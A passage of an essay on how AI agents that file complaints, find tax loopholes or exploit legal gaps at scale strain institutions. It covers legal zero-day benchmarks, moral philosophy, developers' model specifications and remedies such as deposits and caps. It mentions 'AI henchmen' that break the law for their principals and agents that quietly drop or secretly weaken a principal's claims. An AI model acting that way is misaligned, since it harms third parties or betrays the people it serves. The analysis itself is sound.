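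Governments close some gaps quickly. In December 2017, Congress limited the deduction for local property taxes starting in 2018, and people tried to avoid the limit by paying their 2018 taxes early. The tax agency announced within days that this would mostly not work, which it could do quickly because it only had to interpret existing law. Closing a gap can take years when a legislature has to pass a new statute or several countries have to act. Schneier discusses the "Double Irish", an arrangement that let multinational companies shift profits to places with little or no tax. Ireland closed it to new companies in 2015 but allowed existing users to continue until the end of 2020.

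To see why speed matters, suppose advisers find ten usable gaps in a tax code each year and the legislature closes eight. After five years, the code has ten more open gaps than at the start. If agents find 100 a year and the legislature still closes eight, the code has 460 more. Legislators would presumably close the most expensive gaps first, so lost revenue would grow more slowly than the number of gaps, but they would still leave 92 of each year's 100 new gaps open.

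An agent with Schneier's instruction would also behave differently from a person near a legal limit. Bennett Moses mentions that lawmakers may use vague words on purpose, to discourage people from planning their conduct right up to the limit. A person who can't tell exactly where the limit is may keep well away from it. An agent could estimate the chance that a court would rule against its principal, multiply it by the likely cost, and go ahead whenever the expected profit exceeded the result.

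Schneier had doubts about how soon any of this would happen. An AI system would need formal rules, a defined goal and feedback on how well it was doing. Financial systems nearly meet these conditions, so he expected the first hacks there. He thought ambiguity would protect most other human systems for some time, and he predicted that tax lawyers would stay fully employed. He was writing before language models could work through a long statute in ordinary prose, so that protection is probably weaker now. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a way around the ambiguity, using software to translate legal text into a formal language that a planning program can search. The method is meant to help policymakers, because the usual economic models of taxation leave out people who look for clever ways to avoid paying.

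*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models directly on three tasks based on American tax law: checking whether a strategy works, completing one with missing steps, and devising one from scratch. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new, but a single result doesn't show how often this happens. Blair-Stanek and colleagues hope that such models will help tax agencies find abuses, which seems realistic, but a taxpayer could use the same model to devise them.

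Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, looked for a more dangerous ability, which is finding zero-days in the law. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it. A legal zero-day is a newly discovered flaw in how laws work that seriously disrupts government or society, takes effect without a lawsuit and takes weeks or months to repair. It must also come from outside the legal system, which rules out disruptive new legislation.

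The paper's main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members discovered that they held a second citizenship, often through a parent. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The example only partly fits the definition, because two senators resigned before any court had ruled, but the deputy prime minister stayed until the High Court decided against him.

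To avoid searching for real flaws, Sadler and Sherburn asked volunteer lawyers to plant flaws in laws they knew well. Each lawyer made a small, plausible change that stopped the law from working, which usually took three to ten hours. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions excluded conduct that a reader would expect to be illegal. The models received the original and altered texts, with instructions to review the new version for serious problems before it took effect. Another AI system then compared their answers with the lawyers' explanations.

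The best of six models, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The other five scored between about 2% and 7%. Sadler and Sherburn expected lawyers to do much better, but they report no human scores. A real legal system might be easier to exploit than the puzzles in one respect, because it may contain many flaws and an attacker needs only one, whereas each puzzle had a single correct answer. But the lawyers had shortened the puzzles' laws to the relevant sections, which probably made the flaws easier to find.

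The models date from mid-2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Even a 10% success rate would be less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads a statute once is likely to misread it again. The agent would also have to recognise the good answer among the bad ones, so its ability to check strategies may matter as much as its ability to invent them.

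Few principals want to paralyse a government, but this test is also relevant to agents with ordinary commercial goals. People find profitable gaps in a statute the same way, by tracing a definition through it to see what falls outside it.

### The case for leaving the law alone

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues against rushing to legislate for new technology. Dickinson describes a cycle that began with the printing press, in which a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then hasty laws. Members of one recent Congress proposed more than 150 federal bills about AI. He thinks most such bills are unnecessary because general legal principles on harm, contract, property and crime already cover what people do with new technology. Fraud, for example, is still fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses.

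Courts have applied old principles to new tools. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, without needing a law about chatbots. Bennett Moses recounts how the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, long before chatbots, made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

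Dickinson also doubts that legislators would do better than the courts. Legislators can't know how a technology will develop, so they may write rules for a version that soon disappears. Large technology companies have the most to gain from influencing those rules and the most money to spend on it, and a law that is expensive to follow can protect them from smaller competitors. Changing a regulation is so slow that agencies often leave existing ones alone. He accepts that new technology sometimes requires legal change, but thinks the change should be rare, modest and general.

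Courts have only sometimes adapted old rules well to new technology. When businesses began to keep records on computers, a rule of evidence that favoured original documents would have excluded most printouts, so many American courts adapted it. Judges did worse with railway accidents. In the 1840s they had held that railway workers accepted the dangers of the job, partly because they thought the workers were in the best position to prevent accidents. By 1890, better brakes and couplings could prevent many accidents, but only about one in six new freight cars had train brakes, and the old rule gave companies little reason to pay for more. Congress had to intervene in 1893 with a statute that required safety equipment and denied the old defence to companies that didn't install it.

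General principles work best when one person has wronged another and the victim can sue. Coordinated complaints don't fit this pattern well. They involve no fraud if every complaint is true. Negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial losses, let alone for a longer wait. A duty of good faith might help the supplier, because it has a contract with each household, but English law recognises no such general duty. The other customers in the queue have no contract with the households and nobody to sue. The bank run would raise similar problems.

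Even fraud law is harder to apply when an agent acts alone. In Kolt's startup example, one agent prepares glowing forecasts for investors without human oversight. Fraud normally requires that somebody knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The founder may never have read the forecasts, and the agent is not a legal person, so fraud may not apply. An investor might still have a claim against the founder for negligence or breach of contract.

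A principle as broad as good faith also makes outcomes hard to predict. According to *Raz on Gaps*, Raz thought that judges have discretion whenever the law appeals to morality, as English law does when it refuses to enforce certain immoral contracts. The essay treats that view as surprising, because English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding. Good faith is probably similar, with many clear cases and some that nobody can predict. An agent can't settle the unpredictable cases by searching the law for a prohibition.

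Dickinson's argument is about what legislators should do, and it is not permission for agents to use whatever legislators leave open. If anything, it leaves the agents' developers with more to do, because a court can rule on new conduct only after someone has been harmed, found a lawyer and brought a case, which may take years. An agent can find a gap in the law in an afternoon, and other agents built on the same model may find it the same week.

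## How an agent can limit its own use of lawful permissions

Even when the law permits an act, or doesn't settle whether an agent should take it, the agent still has to consider how the act affects other people. The effect of a single act is often tiny. The energy service's 40 caseworkers together close 80 complaints in an eight-hour working day, or one every six minutes. Once a queue has formed, an extra complaint delays everyone behind it by six minutes, which nobody who has waited months would notice. But if agents refer 99,000 extra complaints, these delays add up to a wait of nearly five years for a household that joins the end of the queue.

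### Whether harmless acts can add up to a wrong

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. His argument counts against a household that says it did nothing wrong because six minutes is nothing. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each had one victim and pressed a button a thousand times. No single press made a difference the victim could feel, but together they caused severe pain. The torturers then changed their method, so that each of them pressed a button once and increased the pain of all thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. The victims suffered as much as before, although no torturer now made anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers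 still acted wrongly.

Parfit also warned against ignoring small effects on large numbers of people. If an extra complaint delays 10,000 households by six minutes each, the total delay is 1,000 hours. Some philosophers reject adding the delays together, because no single person loses 1,000 hours. Parfit's argument about sets of acts doesn't depend on this sum, since a household that waits five years has a serious objection of its own.

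Small chances count in a similar way. Suppose the service hires another caseworker, at €50,000 a year, for every 500 extra complaints. Most extra complaints then cost the taxpayer nothing, but each has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a new post, so its expected cost is €100. A complaint with a 5% chance of winning €30 is worth only €1.50 to the household.

That comparison counts against strong complaints as well as weak ones. A complaint with a 60% chance of winning €30 has an expected value of €18, which is far less than €100. A legislature that sets up a free service for small disputes has presumably accepted that deciding them will cost more than the sums at stake, perhaps because suppliers behave better when somebody checks. An agent that weighed only costs and awards would overrule the legislature's decision.

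Parfit also held that the people who together cause a collective harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. A household that fills in the forms by hand in an ordinary year belongs to no such group, because the service can handle its complaint, but it may belong to one if 99,000 others do the same. Whether a small act is wrong can therefore depend on what other people do, which a household rarely knows. An AI agent has somewhat better evidence, because copies of the same model with similar instructions will probably treat similar complaints alike.

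### A right to do wrong

The statute gives the household a right to refer its complaint, but having a right to do something does not settle whether one should do it, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). One of his examples is a man who wins a lottery, spends everything on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Other people may criticise him, but they may not take the money or stop him from spending it. His right protects his choice from interference but gives him no reason to make it. If rights covered only choices that were morally good or indifferent, Waldron argued, they would not protect the decisions that matter most to people.

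So a household can be entitled to refer a weak complaint and still have good reason not to. Waldron was writing about moral rights, but the point is easier to accept for legal rights, because people don't expect those to match morality exactly.

His argument also affects who should decide whether to file. If the right exists to protect the household's choice, an agent that quietly drops the complaint takes that choice away. A friend who won't help write a complaint doesn't interfere with the household's rights, since the household can write it without him. An agent's refusal is closer to interference when the paperwork is hard and most available agents run on the same few models. This is a reason for an agent to explain the case against filing and let the principal decide, at least where the harm from one filing is small.

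### The purpose of a permission and its wording

To explain the case against filing, an agent must first recognise that a use of a permission is questionable. One way is to ask what the permission is for. The European Union used to pay refunds to companies that exported farm products, because prices outside the Union were lower. A German company, Emsland-Stärke, claimed refunds on potato starch that went to Switzerland and came straight back, unaltered, in the same vehicles. The paperwork met every formal condition. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2000 that a company could lose the refund if the purpose of the rules had not been achieved and the company had artificially created the conditions for the refund in order to get the money.

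In the energy example, the referral right presumably exists to settle disputes between customers and suppliers. A woman who thinks her supplier overcharged her is using the right for that purpose, even if she is probably mistaken, but a man who refers twenty trivial complaints so that the supplier will write off his debt is not.

This approach runs into trouble because most laws have several purposes, and some are compromises between people who wanted different things. A legislator may have voted for free referrals to punish suppliers, for example. A reader who can choose among purposes can usually find one that supports the result she prefers. Lawyers called textualists therefore prefer to stay with the wording, while purposivists read it in light of what the law was meant to achieve.

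The two main proposals for building agents around the law differ on this. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, focuses on prohibitions. It proposes giving agents a strong motivation to obey core criminal, constitutional and tort law, but it doesn't require perfect obedience to every law and would let an agent sometimes do things it judges may be illegal. An agent built this way might consider the spirit of a law when deciding how far a prohibition extends, but it would have no reason to do so with the energy complaint, because a statute expressly permits the referral.

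Kolt and colleagues give the spirit of the law a larger role. They treat the choice between textualism (following a rule's wording) and purposivism (following its purpose) as a design decision for each agent, and they deliberately don't pick one for all agents. Legal methods could also guide an agent where the law doesn't fully settle what to do. One such method reads rules in light of general principles such as justice and fairness, which would let an agent question a use that the wording allows. But they think present AI systems can't reason well enough to apply this method effectively. If they are right, a developer might sensibly let an agent use purpose as a reason to raise a concern, but rarely as a reason to refuse.

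### Rights used to harm, and rights used opportunistically

Some legal systems already limit how people may use their rights. Section 226 of the German Civil Code forbids a person to exercise a right when the only possible purpose is to harm someone else. In 1909 Germany's highest court applied it against a landowner who would not let his son onto the grounds of his castle to visit the grave of the son's mother. Article 2 of the Swiss Civil Code is broader. It requires people to exercise their rights in good faith and denies legal protection to the "manifest abuse" of a right.

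English law has no general rule of this kind. In *Bradford v. Pickles* (1895), Edward Pickles dug on his own land and reduced the flow of underground water to the city of Bradford's reservoir. The city said he wanted to force it to buy him out. The House of Lords held that his motive didn't matter, since he was entitled to take the water under his land. Ignoring motive makes the law more certain, because motives are hard to prove and a landowner's rights don't change with a court's opinion of his character.

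An agent often has better evidence of motive than a court would, because the principal may have typed something that makes it fairly clear, such as "send them everything you can until they give up." Principals would soon learn to leave out the reason, though. Even with perfect evidence, the German rule would prohibit very little, because it applies only when harm is the only possible purpose, and a household that refers a weak complaint wants €30. The Swiss rule covers more, but the word "manifest" limits it to obvious cases.

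An agent would also have to know which rule applies. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the agent operates, where its servers are, and where the user or the people affected live. If a landowner in Yorkshire uses an agent on a server in Zurich, the same act could be a protected right or an unprotected abuse, depending on which place's law applies.

In "Equity as Meta-Law" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2021), Harvard law professor Henry Smith explains how judges have handled a related problem. Equity is the part of English and American law that developed in separate courts to correct harsh results under the ordinary rules. Smith argues that one of its main jobs is to control opportunism, meaning undesirable conduct that lawmakers can't define well enough in advance to prohibit. Clever people look for ways around any precise rule, and adding detail to the rule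 creates new ones. Courts therefore apply equity after the fact, to one person at a time, using broad standards such as good faith.

Suppose a builder mistakenly puts a warehouse wall two centimetres over the boundary. The neighbour's strip of land is worth €500, and moving the wall would cost €200,000. The neighbour threatens to have the wall removed unless the builder pays him €150,000. A court can refuse to order the removal and award the neighbour modest compensation instead, so that he keeps his property right but can't use it for extortion.

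An agent could look for similar signs, such as a demand far larger than the loss, or a principal who knows that the other side made an innocent mistake. But unlike a judge, an agent usually hears only its principal's side. Smith's account is also about people who exploit a rule, and 99,000 households that sincerely believe their supplier treated them badly would create just as long a queue as 99,000 opportunists.

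### What if every agent did this?

A more direct way to deal with large numbers is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. This test is usually associated with Immanuel Kant, and the American philosopher Marcus Singer examined it at length in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). Taken literally, the test would make far too many acts wrong. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but it isn't wrong to become a dentist.

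The test works better if the agent asks what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the same thing did it. In an experiment that Sydney Levine and colleagues published in 2020, participants judged whether a fisherman could start using a powerful new hook that would empty the lake if many others used it too. Participants found this less acceptable when many others were interested in the hook, even though none of the others was going to use it. Dentistry passes the test because few people want to be dentists, but many households would accept €30 for no effort.

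This version still rules out too much, as the energy service shows. Each year, households have 1,980,000 grounds for complaint that they don't use. If one in ten is strong, agents that referred only the strong ones would send the service 198,000 extra complaints, and it would need 396 caseworkers on top of its current 40. If agents referred the weak ones too, it would need 3,960 extra caseworkers in total. The service could not cope in either case. That shows it is too small for the right it administers, but it is no reason for a household with a good claim to give it up. The question "what if everyone did this?" is most useful for weak claims, because pursuing them all would do a great deal of harm for very little justified gain.

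The question is less hypothetical for agents than for people. A developer who trains a model to file has in effect decided for all its users, while one person's decision to file barely affects what others decide.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses this reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave. The document asks Claude to imagine a thousand users sending the same message, and to treat its answers as "more like *policies* than individual choices". Its example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or careful, so Claude should tell them which ones not to mix. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would cause harm.

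The exercise was designed for cases where, among a thousand people with different intentions, a few might be dangerous. In the complaints queue, all thousand may be honest, and the harm comes from their number. Claude can easily adapt the exercise by asking what happens if it helps all thousand, as well as who they are.

Anthropic asks Claude to take care when it helps people do things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". Claude should weigh the benefits against how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, and how much difference Claude's help makes. A weak complaint does little harm to any one person, but it affects many, and if the household would never have filled in the forms, the complaint exists only because the agent helped. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for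 what it is asked to do. An agent that searches old emails for complaints nobody has thought of would therefore need a better reason than one that helps an angry customer.

Anthropic is just as worried about excessive caution. It tells Claude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that Claude shouldn't refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms or lecture people who haven't asked for ethical advice. In one passage, Anthropic expressly goes further than the law, saying that laws may not prevent harmful concentrations of power or account for highly capable AI, and that Claude may support checks on power that no law requires. Anthropic took a similar position in its dispute with the Department of War.

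OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The new Spec therefore gives a model some reason to hesitate over a lawful complaint, because a long queue is a foreseeable consequence and professional norms discourage weak claims.

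The strength of that reason depends on who can override it. The Spec ranks its principles by authority. In the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule to comply with applicable laws had the highest authority, so neither developers nor users could override it. The new version makes controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A user can generally change such a principle with an explicit instruction. If a longer queue counts as a side effect, a model would mention it by default but could stop doing so if the user told it to. The firmer limits on serious harm would still apply, but a six-minute delay is far less serious than the harms they cover.

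OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, whereas Anthropic generally ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness. These approaches probably lead to much the same behaviour for a complaint worth €1.50. They would be more likely to lead to different behaviour if a principal insisted on a lawful request that would seriously harm outsiders.

The models don't necessarily behave as either document describes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Mowshowitz (2026) also complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Lawful acts that do harm only in large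 numbers are among these difficult cases.

### One weak complaint, step by step

Suppose an engineer is due between eight and twelve and arrives at twenty past. The supplier apologises and blames the traffic. The annoyed customer asks her agent whether she can complain.

The agent first checks the merit of the complaint by reading the supplier's obligations and the service's published decisions. It finds that customers in her position win about one time in twenty. It should also ask whether she lost anything by waiting. If she missed half a day's pay, the complaint may be much stronger, and an agent that dropped it without asking would have failed her.

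The agent then considers her purpose. She believes the supplier treated her badly and wants somebody to say so, which is what the service is for. If she had written that she wanted to wear the supplier down until it cancelled her debt, the agent would have a reason to decline.

The likely volume is harder to judge. The agent can't see what other households are doing, but it can reason that engineers are often twenty minutes late and that any agent would find the same ground for complaint. It can also look up the service's published waiting time, and a wait of nine months is good evidence that another weak complaint would delay someone else's.

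Next the agent tells her what it has found, in two or three sentences. It explains that she may refer the complaint for free, but that she has about a 5% chance of winning €30 and the decision will take around nine months, partly because the service has more complaints than it can handle. She could also write to the supplier and ask for a goodwill payment, which would probably be quicker. The agent doesn't need to lecture her about adding to the backlog.

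If she still wants to refer the complaint, the agent does it. The statute gives her the choice, and the harm from one complaint is too small to justify taking it away. In other cases the same steps lead elsewhere:

| Complaint | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| The supplier charged her twice for March and won't refund her | Refers it and tells her |
| The engineer was twenty minutes late, and she is annoyed | Explains the odds and the wait, and refers it if she still wants to |
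| The agent finds a late visit in last year's emails, which she had forgotten | Leaves it, and mentions it in its next summary |
| She wants twenty trivial complaints sent until the supplier cancels her debt | Declines, says so, and offers to help with the debt |

Asking the user before referring a complaint can greatly reduce the number of complaints, even though she can always say yes. If 100,000 households have a complaint like the one about the late engineer and their agents refer everything automatically, the service gets 100,000 complaints. If the agents ask first, and one household in ten cares enough to go ahead, it gets 10,000. The question works a little like an ordeal, because it screens out people who don't care much about their complaint. But it is a much lighter burden than two hours of paperwork, and it falls about equally on someone who works shifts and someone who is retired.

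Questions would lose their effect if agents asked them too often. A person who gets a question about a late engineer twice a year will probably read it. If her agent also asks about planning applications, parcels and parking, she will start to approve everything without reading, or tell it never to ask again. An agent can ask less often by using what it already knows. Infobae describes an example from the Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model takes into account the person's earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. Similarly, an agent whose principal has turned down three small complaints could reasonably leave the fourth in the summary instead of asking about it.

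### Disloyalty and losing to rivals

A principal might object that an agent which holds back for the sake of strangers in a queue isn't on her side. She would be right if the agent hid its restraint, and it would betray her trust by deliberately writing a weak complaint or never mentioning that she could make one. Anthropic tells Claude to be open about any part of a task it isn't doing, so that people can look for help elsewhere. Open restraint is easier to reconcile with loyalty. Lawyers already refuse to bring frivolous claims, and their clients don't usually consider them disloyal.

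Loyalty matters more when the other side has an agent too. If the supplier's agent contests every complaint it lawfully can, a customer whose agent holds back is at a disadvantage against an opponent that already has more money and experience. This is one reason an agent should hold back only claims that are weak on their merits. A company's agent should also hold back weak defences as readily as the customer's agent holds back weak complaints.

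Competition between developers can also discourage restraint. O'Keefe and colleagues think there may be a market for "AI henchmen" that break the law for their principals. An agent that does everything the law allows for its principal should sell even better, since its customers don't risk a fine. How much this matters depends on what restraint costs the principal. Dropping two weak complaints a year costs a household about €3 on average, and few people would change agents for that. An agent that declined to use a lawful tax scheme worth €20,000 a year would quickly lose its customers to one that used it, and the tax authority would lose the money anyway.

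Restraint by agents is therefore most practical where each principal gains little and other people together lose a lot, as with weak complaints or reports of café tables left out ten minutes late. Where each principal gains a lot, a developer that holds back alone mostly sends the business to competitors. It may still have moral reasons to refuse, but refusing probably won't reduce the harm much.

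### Acting without seeing the total

An agent that handles one household's affairs has little idea how many others are filing. Claude often has limited context like this, can't always check what it is told or consult a colleague, and may repeat the same mistake across many conversations. Anthropic gives these as general reasons for caution and wants Claude to prefer the mildest response available, such as raising a concern or declining. It also wants Claude to do so before starting a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or not starting.

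Agents can also all make the same mistake when they limit themselves. Suppose every agent holds back weak complaints while the published waiting time is above six months. The queue shrinks, the waiting time falls to five months, and all the agents release their complaints in the same week. The service would then alternate between idle caseworkers and more complaints than they can handle. Human complainants don't behave like this, because they don't all follow the same rule. An agent could avoid the problem by telling its principal the waiting time instead of acting on it, and leaving control of the number of complaints to somebody who can see the total.

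The developer is better placed to do this. Anthropic says that it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation doesn't reveal, and that it uses them to write more specific guidelines for Claude. If a model misreads a rule about late engineers, its developer can correct the mistake once instead of leaving the service to reject 10,000 identical complaints. The developer can also notice that thousands of filings share a template, or that somebody is splitting one large campaign into small tasks that each look innocent. It can spread filings over several weeks to smooth out a surge, provided that nobody misses a deadline as a result, but that wouldn't help if agents refer more complaints in a year than the service can close.

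The agent should continue to judge individual complaints, because their merit and purpose depend on facts that only the principal and her agent know, such as whether she lost half a day's pay. A developer that set the same quota of weak complaints for everyone would turn away some people with a good reason to file.

### Who gave developers the authority?

Limits set by a developer raise the question of legitimacy again, because nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI to manage the queue at a public complaints service. OpenAI seems aware of the problem. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that held back complaints because it had calculated what was best for the public would come close to doing that.

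However, a developer can't avoid the question by doing nothing, because someone has to decide whether an agent searches old emails for complaints and whether it asks before filing them. Letting an agent refer everything automatically is also the developer's decision, and no legislature approved it either. The developer needs much less authority to set a default that each principal can change than to impose a fixed refusal. Publishing the default also helps, because the complaints service, the suppliers and the legislature can then object to it.

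Even a conscientious developer sees only part of the traffic. It may have promised business customers not to read what they send, and nobody monitors an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. If five developers each account for a fifth of the 99,000 extra complaints, each sees about 19,800, nearly a year's work for the service. Each might notice a surge, but none would know that it was only a fifth of the total. They could compare figures and agree on a common limit, but an agreement between competitors to restrict what their products do for customers might raise questions under competition law. The complaints service receives every referral, so it can count them without anyone's agreement.

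## How law and institutions can replace the lost limits

A public body that receives every filing can also change the terms on which it accepts them. In the £200 compensation scheme discussed earlier, an agent that can file a complaint for £1 brings in 10,000 strong complaints, of which 60% succeed, and 90,000 weak ones, of which 5% succeed. Legislators who want to restore a limit can choose among several changes, which bring back different parts of the old obstacles to filing.

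| Repair | What it restores | Whom it can shut out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat fee | A cost for every filing | People who can't afford it, or whose claim is worth less than the fee |
| Deposit that winners get back | A reason to drop weak claims | People without spare cash |
| Yearly cap per person | The effect of fatigue | People with many genuine grievances |
| Proof of identity | Exposure | People without documents, or who fear retaliation |
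| Penalty for baseless claims | The care that a nervous filer used to take | Cautious people with unusual claims |
| Narrower rights | The old number of successful claims | Everyone whose claim falls outside the new rule |
| More capacity, partly through AI | Nothing, because the institution learns to cope without the limit | Nobody directly, though decisions may get less careful |

### A £15 deposit

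Suppose the scheme asks for a £15 deposit and returns it if the complaint succeeds. A person with a weak complaint has a 5% chance of winning £200, worth £10 on average, and a 95% chance of losing the deposit, which costs her £14.25 on average. After the agent's £1, filing is worth £10 − £14.25 − £1 = −£5.25, so she doesn't file. A strong complaint has a 60% chance of succeeding, so filing it is worth £120 − £6 − £1 = £113.

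The scheme now receives all 10,000 strong complaints and none of the weak ones. Of these, 6,000 succeed, compared with 3,600 when people filed by hand. Officials don't need to know the odds precisely, because any deposit between about £9.50 and £297 would deter the weak complaints but not the strong ones. This range is much wider than for a flat fee because people with strong complaints usually get the deposit back.

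The deposit also keeps out the 4,500 weak complaints that would have succeeded. If those complaints deserved to succeed, the company avoids paying £900,000 that it owed.

### Where the deposit fails

The calculation assumes that everyone has £15 to spare. If one person in five doesn't, 2,000 people with strong complaints stay away, and 1,200 of them would have won. The scheme could waive the deposit for them, but it would have to do the same for the fifth of weak complainants who also can't afford it. That would bring back 18,000 weak complaints, which is still far fewer than 90,000.

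People on low incomes often can't get credit to pay a fee, even if they will probably win, and someone who borrows and then loses a good case still has to repay the loan. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, rejects as facile the idea that people who will probably win can borrow the money for court fees.

Charging a fee can be a poor way to screen out weak claims. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for bringing a case to an employment tribunal. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded also fell. Someone owed £300 in wages had little reason to risk a £390 fee, even with a strong case. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017. A judge can still order a party whose argument has little reasonable prospect of success to pay a deposit of up to £1,000, after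 looking into what that party can pay. This is fairer than a general fee but saves less time, because a judge has to read the claim first.

A deposit also works fairly only if decisions are unbiased. In this scheme, it discourages anyone whose chance of winning is below about 7.4%. If caseworkers wrongly reject nearly all complaints from people who write poor English, those people will stop filing, and the scheme will lose the data that might have revealed the bias. A scheme that keeps forfeited deposits also has a financial incentive to reject complaints. Legislators can remove that incentive by sending the money elsewhere.

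The deposit makes harassment more expensive, but not expensive enough to stop a company that can absorb the loss. Suppose a competitor finds 10,000 customers with weak complaints, offers to pay their deposits and the agent's charge, and lets them keep any award. The competitor spends about £152,500. If each complaint costs the target company £50 to answer, the target spends £500,000.

Debt collection exposes another weakness in refunding the deposit to plaintiffs who win. Arbel reports that the trouble of suing keeps professional debt buyers from claiming less than $500, and often less than $1,000. AI could make those small claims worthwhile. But *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that more than 70% of defendants in American debt cases lose because they never respond, even though many of the cases have no merit. A debt buyer would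 therefore usually get its deposit back, often only because the defendant didn't respond.

### Caps, identity and ticket bots

A yearly cap works best when a few people file a great deal. In the planning example, 1,000 residents whose agents object to every application send 400,000 objections a year. A cap of five each would reduce that to at most 5,000, which would take about 417 hours to read. The energy service would gain much less, because it faces a million households with two grounds for complaint each. A cap of one complaint per household would still allow a million complaints, fifty times what the service can handle.

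A cap also works only if one person can't pose as many. In the United States, concert ticket sellers often limit how many tickets each person may buy, and brokers use software to get around the limit. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids anyone to circumvent the technical measures that a seller uses to enforce its posted limits and purchasing rules. The Act doesn't set a limit itself or forbid the use of software to buy tickets, so an AI agent that buys two tickets for a fan is generally within the law unless it has to get past a test that the seller uses to keep software out.

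The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, brought its first case under it in January 2021, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Brings First BOTS Act Case Against Online Ticket Brokers*. Three groups of brokers had resold tickets for an estimated $26.1 million. The Verge Today's *Ftc ticket scalping bots act first fine* reports that they agreed to $31.6 million in penalties but paid only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. That payment was about 14% of their resale revenue. A broker who expected to pay that much, and only if caught, might reasonably treat the penalty as a business expense.

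The next case came more than four years later. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to give the Act priority, according to Claims Journal (2025), and that August the agency sued Key Investment Group, a broker that had allegedly bought hundreds of thousands of tickets. The National Consumers League noted that this was only the second time the FTC had enforced the Act in nearly a decade. PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics* reports the company's reply that Congress had aimed the law at malicious software and that the FTC was using it against legitimate businesses.

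In July 2026 the FTC filed a complaint against another ticket broker, Elite Events, which allegedly used hundreds of fictitious accounts, virtual credit card numbers and services that disguise a computer's location (Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*). The proposed penalty is over $10.7 million, but the broker will pay $300,000 unless it has misrepresented its finances (MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics*).

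Whether a seller enforces its limits also depends on its own interests. The FTC's September 2025 lawsuit against Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleges that in 2020 Ticketmaster studied how enforcing its limits on brokers would affect its finances (Bloomberg Government's *Ticketmaster, Live Nation Sued by FTC Over Ticket Resales*). Ticketmaster earns fees on both new and resold tickets, so it can earn money twice from a broker who breaks the limit. A complaints service gains nothing from fictitious complainants and would probably be more willing to check for them.

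Australia's 2025 freedom-of-information bill proposed banning anonymous requests and charging a fee. Requiring names makes it harder for one agent to pose as a thousand citizens, but it can also deter an employee from requesting documents about her own department. A service can reduce this harm by verifying that a person is real and has not reached her request limit, without telling the recipient who she is.

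### Slowing things down on purpose

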